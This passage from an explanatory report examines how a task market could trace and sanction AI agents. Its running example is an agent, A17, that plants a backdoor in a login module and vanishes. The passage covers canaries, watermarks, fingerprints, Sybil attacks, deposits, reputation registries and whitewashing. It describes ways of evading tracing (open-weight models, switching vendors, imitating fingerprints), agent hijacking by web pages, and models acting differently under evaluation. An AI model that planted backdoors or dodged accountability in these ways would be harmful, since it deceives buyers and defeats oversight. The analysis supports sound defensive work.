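Even a low false-match rate produces many false matches in a large search. At the strict setting for conversations, which plants nine properties and requires six, the vendor finds the right session 79% of the time and falsely matches 0.2% of the others. If 100,000 sessions are active in the window, the expected results are:

- false matches: 100,000 × 0.002 = 200
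- true matches: 1 × 0.79 = 0.79

A session picked at random from the results would therefore have only about a 0.4% chance of being the right one, and there is a 21% chance that the results don't include the right session. At the five-property setting in the table, the same window would produce about 1,500 false matches.

A window of that size is plausible for a large vendor. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) cites a count of more than 6.6 billion agent requests in one month of 2026, or about 150,000 a minute, although one session can make several requests.

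The market can shorten the list by narrowing the window. If only 1,000 sessions are active in that window, about two false matches are expected. The market could also contact the agent again with a newly drawn set of properties and keep only the accounts that match both times. If errors in the two rounds are independent, that leaves 100,000 × 0.002² = 0.4 false matches on average, but the chance of finding the right account falls to 0.79², or 62%. The errors may not be independent, because an account whose users often write in these ways could match twice.

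Chocron and colleagues therefore present the output as a list of candidates for people to review. Acting on every match would suspend about 200 innocent accounts to catch one guilty one, so the safeguards around such requests matter.

### Where canaries cannot reach

If A17's operator runs an open-weight model on its own computer, no vendor has records to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their method. Open-weight models are good enough to write a login module, so a determined operator can avoid being traced through a vendor, though it may have to accept a weaker model and pay for its own hardware.

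The method also works only if vendors have kept their records and agree to search them. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days at a US agency's valid request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again, but warns that it may not keep the records without such a request, so they could already be gone three weeks after A17's delivery. An operator can also switch between vendors, as the one behind the matplotlib incident did. Every vendor that might have received the canary therefore has to take part, because the right account could be with one that refuses.

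Finally, the investigator needs an opportunity to give the agent some input. A scam agent that talks to its victims for weeks offers many opportunities, while an agent that delivers one file and disappears may offer none.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and model fingerprints also help trace AI activity, but they usually identify a model, not an account. A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal, and Nian and colleagues describe one for cases where logs are missing. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" ones, and the model slightly favors green. If half of all tokens would normally be green, a 200-token text without a watermark should contain about 100 green ones. Such a text would contain 130 or more by chance only about once in 90,000 cases, so a vendor that finds 130 can conclude that its model probably wrote the text.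 The vendor can't tell which account produced it, because every customer's text carries the same kind of signal.

A vendor could instead give each customer a different watermark. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a scheme that checks a text's watermark against each user in turn, and so can trace the text to the user who generated it. Unlike a newly planted canary, this could work on A17's module even after A17 had left. But the vendor must have watermarked the output in advance. Tracing may also need more text than detection, and may fail if editing has removed too much of the watermark.

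A per-user watermark can also point to the wrong customer, which *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) calls a "false accusation". The paper reports no false accusations in a test with a strict threshold. Customers may object to such tracking even when it is accurate. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) notes significant pushback from users and proposes a watermark for estimating how common AI text is while limiting the evidence about any single text.

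*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan et al., 2026) places an owner's identifier in an agent's choice of actions. Such a mark could help an honest operator show which agent was its own, but A17's operator would have no reason to add one. The paper also points out that earlier designs were tested only for whether someone could remove the mark, not for whether someone could forge another owner's.

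A fingerprint identifies a model or program by its existing habits, so no one has to mark it in advance. In Yan and colleagues' method, a website asks a visiting agent multiple-choice questions with no right answer. When they asked models to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe in all 20 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant in 18. The answers to ten such questions identified the model from among 25 with 99.0% accuracy. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) looks for similar habits in the order and timing of a browsing agent's clicks and scrolls.

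Other fingerprints identify the agent software. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined network data with mouse and keyboard behavior on a test website. Their classifier distinguished six agent products from each other, from people and from ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy, though only under controlled conditions.

| Method | Who prepares it | What a match normally identifies |
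|---|---|---|
| Canary | The investigator, before the agent reads it | An account with a vendor |
| Ordinary text watermark | The vendor, before the model writes | The vendor's model |
| Per-user text watermark | The vendor, separately for each customer | An account with a vendor |
| Behavioral watermark | Whoever runs the agent | The owner named in the mark |
| Fingerprint | The investigator, by collecting samples from known models or agents | A model or an agent product |

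The market could use a fingerprint to decide which vendor to ask first, but the fingerprint alone would not identify A17's operator. It could also point to the wrong vendor. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cites research in which a provider could tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

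## Sybil attacks and ways to limit identities

Even if the market traced A17 to a vendor account, it would not know how many other agents on the market belong to the same party. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that large networks cannot realistically prevent one party from posing as many (a Sybil attack) unless a central authority vouches for the participants.

### Douceur's argument

Douceur's model favors the defender by assuming that every message reaches everyone within a known time, nobody can block the network, and the cryptography is sound. His argument starts from what a participant can learn about strangers.

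1. To learn whether two identities belong to different parties, a participant can ask a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or rely on other participants' word. Without an authority, only the last two options remain.
2. A test can show that two parties are separate only if it demands something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. It therefore measures resources.
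3. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the market sets a puzzle that an ordinary laptop can just solve in time, an operator who rents the power of 500 laptops can register 500 agents.
4. The tests must be simultaneous. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle, reuse the same computer for the next, and register any number of agents.
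5. Fake identities can vouch for each other. If the market admits any newcomer that ten existing agents recommend, its 100 dishonest agents can admit as many fakes as they like.

Honest agents can also recommend fake identities. Suppose the market's 900 honest agents test newcomers at different times. An attacker with one laptop can then present a different identity to each group of ten agents and collect ten honest recommendations for each of 90 identities.

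Douceur concludes that without an authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless three conditions hold: all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of recommendations required exceeds the number of dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

Storage is a partial exception to the need for simultaneous tests. A tester can give each identity a large file of random data and keep asking for pieces of it. An attacker with 500 identities then has to keep 500 files, however long the testing takes. But honest participants also have to give up most of their disk space.

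An authority can also be implicit. Some systems identify each machine by its internet address, so they rely on the organizations that allocate addresses. Douceur warns that a change in how those organizations work can weaken such a system even if the system itself stays the same.

### What 9,000 copies do to the witnesses

When one agent in ten was dishonest, the chance that six random witnesses were all dishonest was one in a million. Now suppose one dishonest operator registers 9,000 more copies of its agent. The market has 10,000 agents, of which 9,100, or 91%, are dishonest. The chance becomes

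0.91⁶ ≈ 0.57

| Copies added | Dishonest share of agents | Chance that six random witnesses are all dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 900 | 53% | 2% |
| 9,000 | 91% | 57% |
| 99,000 | 99.1% | 95% |

With 9,000 copies, more than 5,000 dishonest agents would have no honest witness. The market would need 147 witnesses per agent to bring the chance of this back down to one in a million. Using 147 witnesses instead of six would generate about 600 times as much traffic in shared log heads, and the operator could undo the improvement by registering more copies.

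Voting fares no better. A random committee of 100 would contain about 91 dishonest agents, well over the 67 votes needed for a decision.

PeerReview would still protect honest agents from false proofs, but the copies could do more damage where the market relies on opinions. For example, thousands of copies posing as independent code reviewers could report that a competitor's harmless module is harmful. The copies would also need little compute, since a witness that always reports "no fault found" hardly needs to call a language model.

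### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how easily one owner can register many agents. The widely quoted average of 88 agents per owner comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz on a flaw in the site. Moltbook's web pages contained a key to its database, and the site had not turned on the rules that limit what a holder of that key can read, so Wiz's researchers could open the tables directly. The agents table exposed about 1.5 million login tokens, and the owners table listed more than 17,000 people. Wiz reported the flaw on January 31, and Moltbook finished fixing it early the next day.

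The average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had, because Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register them. Wiz's Gal Nagli said he had directed his agent to register a million users, according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). His earlier post on X, cited in eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, gave the number as 500,000. Everyone else had about 29 agents on average if a million of the 1.5 million were his, or about 59 if 500,000 were. It is unclear how many of his registrations were in the database when Wiz counted.

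An "owner" was also just an account, not a verified person. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts on X and found that 30.9% had no followers. Some of the accounts without followers may have belonged to newcomers, but one person could have opened many of them. Most registered agents were apparently inactive. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 agents that had posted or commented by March 29, though it could not collect every comment.

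Researchers have also looked for signs that several agents shared an operator. *The Moltbook Illusion* put 31% of 22,020 early agents into groups of three or more with nearly identical names, the largest with 167 members. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 13.7% of 27,270 agents showed at least one of four signs: duplicate posts, synchronized activity, numbered names, and replies to their own posts.

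These signs are weak evidence. Strangers could easily choose the same name, such as "Gpt", and an agent that replies to itself does not reveal a second account. An operator would also probably evade most of these checks by having a language model vary the names and the writing.

### Certification and phone numbers

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. The certifying authority has to ensure that each party gets only one certificate, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check. It also has to find and revoke lost or stolen certificates. Even if an issuer correctly links A17's key to an operator, that operator may hold other certificates under other names.

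*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) warns that AI systems can increasingly produce images and video that pass remote checks by selfie or video call. An authority that wants to count people therefore needs evidence from the physical world, such as a visit to an office or a passport issued after an in-person visit.

Many services use a phone number as a cheaper substitute. But one number can often support several accounts, as Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, point out. If a number costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account costs a further *c*, then the cost of *g* accounts is

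K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c

where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up. Suppose a number costs $2 and supports five accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents. The market might assume that 9,000 copies would cost 9,000 × $2.10, or $18,900. The operator would need only 1,800 numbers and would pay $4,500.

Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that per-account estimates overstated an attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite a study of Google accounts in which 58% of abusive accounts used a phone number shared by at least five accounts. In this example, limiting each number to one account would remove the attacker's discount from sharing a number across accounts, without raising the price for an honest operator with one agent. The model does not cover an attacker who gives up a number and later uses it again.

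### Computing work

In a proof-of-work scheme, each identity has to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing but is easy to check. For example, the market could send a random number and ask for a string that, when attached to the number, produces a hash ending in a certain number of zero bits. The only known method is trial and error, and each extra zero bit doubles the average work.

If a puzzle takes a laptop one minute, registering 9,000 copies takes the same laptop just over six days. The market could instead require every agent to solve a new puzzle in the same minute, so that the operator would need the computing power of 9,000 laptops. However, the market would have to repeat the test regularly, and honest agents would have to spend computation on it each time.

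Maleki and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which concluded that proof of work would fail against spam because spammers could use large numbers of hijacked computers. Any computational puzzle hard enough to stop them would also burden legitimate senders. The problem could be worse among AI agents, because some operators own racks of graphics chips while others run a small program on a home computer and call a vendor's model. A puzzle easy enough for a home computer would hardly slow an operator with racks of chips.

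Bitcoin instead uses proof of work to give participants influence in proportion to their computing power, without trying to count them. Splitting a computer's work among 9,000 identities therefore gives its owner no extra influence. Douceur's argument still holds, since there is no way to determine how many parties are in the network, but Bitcoin does not depend on that number.

### Money at stake

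Deposits can work the same way. Suppose each of the original 1,000 agents deposits $50, and the market chooses witnesses in proportion to their deposits. The dishonest agents hold $5,000 of the $50,000, or 10%. If they spread the $5,000 over 9,100 identities, their share is still 10%, and the chance of six dishonest witnesses stays at one in a million. To reach 91%, they would have to deposit $455,000. The market does not need simultaneous tests, because the same $50 cannot back two deposits at once.

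AI does not make money less scarce, but a refunded deposit costs an operator only the use of the money. At 5% annual interest, tying up another $450,000 for a week costs about $430. The deposit is a strong deterrent only if the market can keep it after proving misconduct. Choosing witnesses by deposit also favors the rich, and a wealthy dishonest operator could buy a majority.

A market also has to verify that payments are real. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering and rating AI agents on public blockchains. On Base, one of these blockchains, it flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed proof of payment as Sybil activity, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. It recommends that the system check that each payment reached the rated agent's registered wallet before the rating was posted. This would stop invented payments, but an operator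 could still pay its own agent from a second wallet and lose little more than the transaction fee.

### Social links

Other defenses rely on trust between people, assuming that an attacker can create accounts more easily than friendships. SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit represent participants as a network in which each link stands for a trust relationship. The attacker can add any number of fake identities and link them to each other, but each link between a fake and an honest participant, called an attack edge, requires that participant's trust.

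In SybilGuard, each participant traces a path through the network from friend to friend, following random choices that each participant along the way fixed in advance. Honest participants accept a newcomer if the newcomer's path crosses their own. Fake identities' paths can reach honest participants only through attack edges, and paths that use the same edge in the same direction merge, so each attack edge can bring in only a limited number of fake identities. SybilLimit uses many shorter paths and compares the last edge in each.

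*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) compared the two designs in a simulated network with a million honest participants.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack edge, in theory | At most on the order of √n × log n | At most on the order of log n |
| Fakes accepted per attack edge, in the simulation | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges at which the limit stops working | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
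| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest participants | About 500 | About 100,000 |

These limits require a "fast-mixing" network, in which a short random walk from any participant soon ends at an almost random place. Yu and colleagues tested three real networks and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, object that this test was indirect and that Yu and colleagues had first removed participants with few links. When they measured mixing directly, several networks of scientists, email contacts and product reviewers needed 200 to 400 steps before the walk's endpoint was fairly close to random, and the blogging site LiveJournal needed 1,500 to 2,500.

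Those figures describe the worst starting points, but most other starting points also needed more than the 10 or 15 steps used to test SybilLimit. Networks based on personal acquaintance, which best fit the assumption about trust, tended to be among the slowest. Real networks often consist of close communities with few links between them, so an honest person in a distant community can look fake.

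The assumption that attack edges are scarce also failed on Renren, then China's largest social network. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 668,000 fake accounts that Renren had caught. About 80% had no link to another fake. They had befriended ordinary users instead, who accepted 26% of the requests sent by a sample of 1,000 fakes. The largest connected group had 63,541 fakes and 9.8 million attack edges, or 155 per account. At SybilLimit's rate of ten fakes per edge, that many edges would let in 98 million fakes. Renren may have missed fakes that behaved differently, but the ones it caught show that attack edges can be plentiful.

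AI probably makes attack edges even easier to create, because one operator can now keep up thousands of friendly conversations. Links between agents may not represent trust. If the market counted completed jobs as links, A17's operator could create them by having its copies hire each other and do small, honest jobs for strangers.

In *SoK*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues recommend a more modest goal than classifying everyone. Each participant can rank others by how closely they are connected to it and accept only as many as it needs. A buyer could start with a few operators it knows and choose six witnesses from their close contacts. This would give the buyer better witnesses, but would not identify which of the market's 10,000 agents are fake.

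### Proof of personhood

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. When the holder signs up for a service, their device proves that it has a valid credential and produces a pseudonym for that service. A second registration with the same credential produces the same pseudonym, so the service can recognize a repeat user. Different services cannot match a holder's pseudonyms, even if they cooperate with each other and the issuer.

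The credential shows that a person enrolled, but not whether that person or a program is now using the account, or how many programs the person runs. Adler and colleagues expect people to use credentials to vouch for AI assistants. If the market allows any number of agents per credential, A17's operator needs only one credential for all 9,000 copies. If it allows ten, the operator needs 900 credentials, which 300 people could supply if the market accepts three issuers.

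People may be willing to rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge if services don't limit the number of accounts per credential. People would verify accounts and hand them over to bots, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent. Credentials that expire, or that require holders to verify themselves again, would make this harder. Limiting the number of agents per credential would also force anyone operating many agents to pay more people.

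After finding the backdoor, the market could block the pseudonym behind A17 and stop its holder from registering again with the same credential. But the privacy protection would prevent both the market and the issuer from using the credential to find out whom the buyer should sue.

Some services already link many agents to one person. Quartz reports that World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises to issue each person an anonymous ID, and that its AgentKit software lets them register one or more agents under that ID. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains how Exa's search service uses this system. When an agent without an account requests a search, Exa sends it a challenge to sign. Exa then looks up the agent's key in a registry to find the anonymous ID of the person behind it, and checks whether that person has any free searches left. Because the limit applies to the person,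 running more agents doesn't provide more free searches.

The task market could limit witness assignments in the same way, so the 9,000 copies together would get one person's share. It could also suspend all of that person's agents after proving that one had cheated. The link between the person and the agents would not show that the person had approved or known about A17's backdoor.

### Agents per accountable party

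A software company may have good reasons to run 300 agents on the market, and a limit of one agent per person would exclude it. The number of agents per accountable party is a more useful measure than the number of agents alone. An accountable party is a person or organization that the market can question, charge or exclude. A high number per party is a warning sign mainly when the agents pretend to be unrelated, since their operator may be trying to win votes or fill witness groups.

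The market could let operators run as many agents as they like but choose witnesses by operator. It would draw six operators at random, then one agent from each. Suppose each of the original 1,000 agents has a different operator, and one dishonest operator added all 9,000 copies. Only 100 of the 1,000 operators are dishonest, so the chance of six dishonest witnesses falls from 57% back to about one in a million, no matter how many copies the operator adds.

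This moves the Sybil problem from agents to operators, since one person could set up many companies. Companies usually cost more than accounts and leave public records, but the market would have to check who owns them. Moltbook's owner accounts would not have been enough.

Counting operators also fails if an attacker takes over other people's agents, which Reid and colleagues classify as a Sybil attack. If a malicious web page hijacked 600 of the market's 900 honest agents, 70% of the original 1,000 would be under dishonest control. The chance that six witnesses were all under dishonest control would be about 12%, even though each agent had a different, correctly identified operator.

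## Reputation, deposits and exclusion when identities are cheap

Attribution deters misconduct only if the overseer can take something from the party it identifies. The market could keep A17's deposit, or exclude A17 and make its record of good ratings worthless. An operator that cares only about money has no reason to cheat when

G < p(D + V)

G is the gain from misconduct, and p is the chance that the market discovers the misconduct and attributes it to the right party. D is the deposit, and V is the value of the identity's record, meaning the extra profit its owner expects to earn from it.

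Suppose that planting a backdoor earns A17's operator $500. If the market discovers 40% of backdoors and attributes half of those, the probability p of catching the operator is 0.2. A new account's record is worth almost nothing, so the deposit must exceed $500 / 0.2, or $2,500. If better attribution raised p to 0.8, a deposit of just over $625 would be enough. A valuable record also reduces the deposit needed. If A17's ratings would bring in an extra $10 on each of its next 200 jobs, the record's value V is $2,000, and with p at 0.2 the deposit only has to exceed $500.

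The market must also hold the deposit until somebody finds the backdoor. A17 closed its account within three weeks, so a market that refunded deposits on closing would have had nothing to take. A deposit sized for one job also cannot deter an operator from cheating on many jobs at once. If A17 delivered 20 backdoored modules at once, the market would almost certainly catch at least one (1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%), but the operator would gain $10,000 and lose only $2,500.

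### Small operators and large harms

A company can easily afford a $2,500 deposit, but a student with one agent that formats spreadsheets may not be able to. Friedman and Resnick (2001) examine the same problem with entry fees in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their example, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy participants than to poor ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy from misbehaving keeps the poor out. They conclude that even the best single fee will often exclude some participants and still fail to deter the richest.

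The market can reduce this problem by matching the deposit to the job. If an agent can gain at most $10 by cheating on a spreadsheet, a deposit of just over $50 is enough at the same p. Login modules would still require the large deposit, so small operators would lose access to the better-paid work.

Some gains are too large for any practical deposit. If the backdoor let a thief steal customer data worth $100,000, the deposit would have to exceed $500,000. Compensation, by contrast, depends on the victim's loss, which may be far greater than the culprit's gain. A $2,500 deposit could deter a $500 fraud and still cover only a small part of what the fraud cost the shop. For harms of this size, the market needs an insurer or an operator whose assets a court can reach.

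### Whitewashing and the distrust of newcomers

Exclusion does little harm to an operator that can come back. In whitewashing, a party drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat it as a separate threat from Sybil attacks. A whitewasher needs only one identity at a time, so a market with no duplicate accounts could still have many returning cheats.

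Friedman and Resnick study whitewashing with a game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator earns 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. Everyone can see what each identifier did in the past. In every round, some players leave and the same number of new ones join.

If identifiers are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. If identifiers are free to replace, a player can cheat, collect 2 points and return as a newcomer, which is called whitewashing. To prevent this, the other players have to put newcomers at a disadvantage. In the scheme that Friedman and Resnick analyze, newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. When a tenth of the players leave each round, established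 players must cheat newcomers at least about 58% of the time to make whitewashing unprofitable.

Because of this distrust, the group loses a fraction α/(2 − α) of the points it could have earned, where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is 5.3% if a tenth leave and 11.1% if a fifth leave, so easily replaced identities do more harm in a market where agents come and go quickly. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. If players never made mistakes, they could do better by threatening to stop all cooperation after a single act of cheating, but in practice one mistake would then end all trade.

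Friedman and Resnick describe online card traders who collected such dues by making newcomers send their card first and trust the other side to reciprocate. The task market could likewise pay new agents a month after delivery. Every act of cheating is visible in the game, but the market catches only one backdoor in five. A whitewasher pays new dues only when caught, so the dues would have to be worth more than $2,500 to deter a $500 fraud.

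### Identifiers that cannot be replaced

Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies at most one pseudonym per person in each market. Anyone can still use an ordinary identifier, but others will distrust it, so honest participants choose the once-in-a-lifetime kind. Newcomers who use one then don't have to accept poor treatment while they build a reputation.

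A blind signature lets the intermediary do this without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Suppose the intermediary uses a toy RSA key with the public numbers 33 and 3 and the private key 7, and the hash of the operator's new pseudonym is 5.

1. The operator picks a secret number, 2, and raises it to the power 3, which gives 8. It multiplies the hash by 8 to get 40, and the remainder after division by 33 is 7. It sends the 7 to the intermediary under its real name.
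2. The intermediary confirms that the operator has no pseudonym yet and signs the 7 by raising it to the power 7. The remainder is 28.
3. The operator divides 28 by its secret number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5, since 14³ leaves a remainder of 5.

The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28, so it cannot recognize the pseudonym when the operator uses it. Adler and colleagues later proposed personhood credentials, which rely on a similar promise of one pseudonym per person per service. Borrowed identities can defeat both schemes.

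With a permanent identifier, exclusion takes away all the operator's potential future earnings on the market. That can be a much larger V than the value of a few good ratings, and it doesn't require a deposit from an operator with little money.

### Why a neutral score can be copied

A reputation function turns the ratings that agents give each other into scores. It is symmetric if it looks only at the pattern of ratings and ignores who the agents are, so that swapping their names changes nothing. Symmetry sounds fair, but Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric function can resist Sybil attacks. A small graph shows the difficulty. Two buyers, B and C, have recommended an honest agent, H. A17's operator registers three new identities and has them repeat the pattern:

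```
real agents:       B  ──►  H  ◄──  C
A17's copies:      B' ──►  H' ◄──  C'
```

Any symmetric function, however sophisticated, has to give H' the same score as H, because the two positions differ only in their names. If the real network has 1,000 agents, the operator can copy all 1,000.

An asymmetric measure avoids this by starting from someone in particular. Suppose each link shows how much money one party would risk on another:

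```
buyer ──$50──► H ──$10──► A17 ──$1,000──► each copy
buyer ──$50──► K ──$10──► A17
```

The buyer's trust in an agent is the maximum flow, the largest amount that can reach the agent along these links. All paths to A17 and its copies pass through the two $10 links, so no copy can score more than $20, however highly the copies rate each other.

Each copy can still score $20. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that maximum flow caps each fake identity's score, but the total grows with the number of fakes. With 9,000 copies, the total would reach $180,000.

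*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) closes this gap for payments between agents. When a buyer pays a copy $20, the system reserves that amount on every link along the way, so other copies cannot draw on it. Good or neutral feedback releases the reserved amount, and bad feedback uses it up permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, honest agents' money at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

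The limit covers payments but not the damage a bad delivery causes. It also depends on quick feedback. The buyer of A17's module was satisfied for three weeks, and positive feedback during that time would have freed the $20 for the next victim.

Asymmetric measures also lack the single public score that makes ratings convenient. Two buyers may see different scores for the same agent. Someone also has to choose the starting points, and AgentValve uses a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest. An honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet scores zero. In AgentValve it gets its first link by paying a fee to one of the trusted agents, so newcomers still have to pay dues.

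### Fake reviews in public agent registries

Public registries already offer ratings for AI agents. Blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined about 155,000 ratings in the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the type of payment agents normally use there. The registry's only safeguard stops an agent's owner or authorized operators from rating it, but an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet.

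To look for coordination, the researchers traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and flagged reviewers who shared a source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Share flagged | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | Median cost of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

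The flagged shares are probably less reliable than the figures on missing evidence, because unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange could also receive their first money from the same wallet. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some individual cases are much clearer. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets then did nothing more.

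The cost figures don't depend on the flags. On scales that appeared to run from 0 to 100, one perfect rating was enough to lift the median agent above 90. One extreme rating could also ruin a good record, because the registry accepts almost any number and its summary function takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

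In the deterrence condition, V is at most the cost of building an equally convincing record under another name. If buyers relied only on these scores, that cost would be less than a cent on Base, and the threat of losing a good rating would deter almost nobody.

### The "dissociative identity" argument

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues from five premises that reputation would fail for language-model agents even if nobody faked a review. It compares rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose distinct personality states share one name.

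1. **Reputation needs a lasting subject.** Past conduct has to predict future conduct, and the subject has to care about losing its good name and be unable to replace itself cheaply.
2. **An agent is a collection of replaceable parts.** Its operator can change the model, prompt, tools or memory while the name and the ratings stay the same.
3. **Its character is not fixed.** A different prompt can make the same model behave very differently, and its behavior can drift in a long conversation. Some models have behaved well under evaluation and differently elsewhere.
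4. **It may not internalize sanctions.** Using a model does not change its weights. If someone writes a punishment into an agent's context, the agent can express regret, but the lesson disappears when the context resets.
5. **It is easy to copy and discard.** An operator can replace an excluded agent with an identical one in seconds.

Researchers have concluded that an agent's rating is tied to its name, but its behavior depends on the configuration behind that name, which can change. A good score can therefore give buyers false confidence. An agent could also build a record by completing many small jobs in a few hours, then use it to cheat once on a valuable job.

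The second premise is the strongest, since the market's certificate checks would also miss a change of model if the key stayed the same. The fourth does not fully support the conclusion, because a rating can be a useful prediction even if its subject feels nothing, as with reviews of a kitchen appliance. Hu and colleagues reply that manufactured goods stay the same after the review and have a liable manufacturer, while agents can change silently. This reply also depends on the second premise, and a stable configuration with a liable operator would address much of it.

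They propose instead to constrain agents in advance. They would cryptographically bind an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. Monitoring software would compare the agent's actions with its declared behavior, and automated controls would restrict or stop the agent if it deviated.

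Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how fine-grained the binding should be. A17's memory changes with every job, so a strict rule would keep erasing its record, while a loose rule could miss a new prompt with instructions to add backdoors. Monitoring also needs a description of forbidden behavior, and nobody had one that covered the second password.

### When sanctions on the operator fail

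One response is to punish the operator. A fine can influence a company's later decisions, and the company chooses the model, the prompt and how carefully to test them. If the market attaches ratings and deposits to operator 52 instead of agent A17, changing A17's parts or replacing it with a copy no longer clears the record. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's hosted services, whose operators are identifiable and can bear the consequences. For those services, their argument supports rating operators rather than agents.

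They expect the reply to fail as chains of delegation grow longer, because a person at the top may then take the blame for conduct they could neither understand nor control. If a web page hijacked a subagent three steps below operator 52, fining the operator could still encourage more careful testing. But it would not deter the attacker, and beyond a certain point more care would make little difference.

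In the extreme case, nobody is responsible for the agent. Hu and colleagues give as examples agents created by other agents, abandoned agents that are still running, and agents that pay for their own computing from wallets they control. They say the web is moving in this direction, but they don't measure how common such agents are. In the July attack, by contrast, the operator was a well-known company.

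Sanctions on operators can also fail for reasons unrelated to language models. The market may be unable to identify the operator, or the operator may live where no court will enforce a judgment. An operator with only $1,000 can lose little more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $1,000 one. A shell company can whitewash as an agent does, by closing and reopening under a new name, though usually at greater cost.

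Arbel and colleagues propose a legal remedy for agents without a clear owner, which Hu and colleagues discuss. The remedy is an "algorithmic corporation", run by AIs and owned by people, that could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A victim could then sue the corporation, but could recover only what it owned or what the law made its owners pay.

A market can hold a deposit from an agent whose owner it cannot identify. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but they call this economic regulation rather than reputation. The distinction matters little to the buyer. If A17 had been an abandoned agent with $2,500 on deposit, the market could have paid that money to the shop, even though losing the deposit would have deterred nobody.

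## Privacy, false accusation and control over identity

Most sanctions in a market require identifying who is behind an agent, and the records that make this possible also expose people who have done nothing wrong.

### What an agent's records reveal about its user

Suppose A17's operator also rents the agent to private users. One of them, a nurse, is looking for a new job and doesn't want her hospital to know. She asks A17 to find a cheap flight that suits her medical condition so she can get to an interview. This adapts an example from Flanagan, who points out that such a task reveals much more than a list of airline websites would. It can show what the user wanted, what limits she faced and which decisions she was willing to delegate.

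A17 signs its requests to a travel site, a recruitment site and a medical-advice site with the same key. Each site sees only the requests sent to it, but if the sites compare records, they can use the key to link all the requests. If one site knows the nurse's name, the other two can then learn it.

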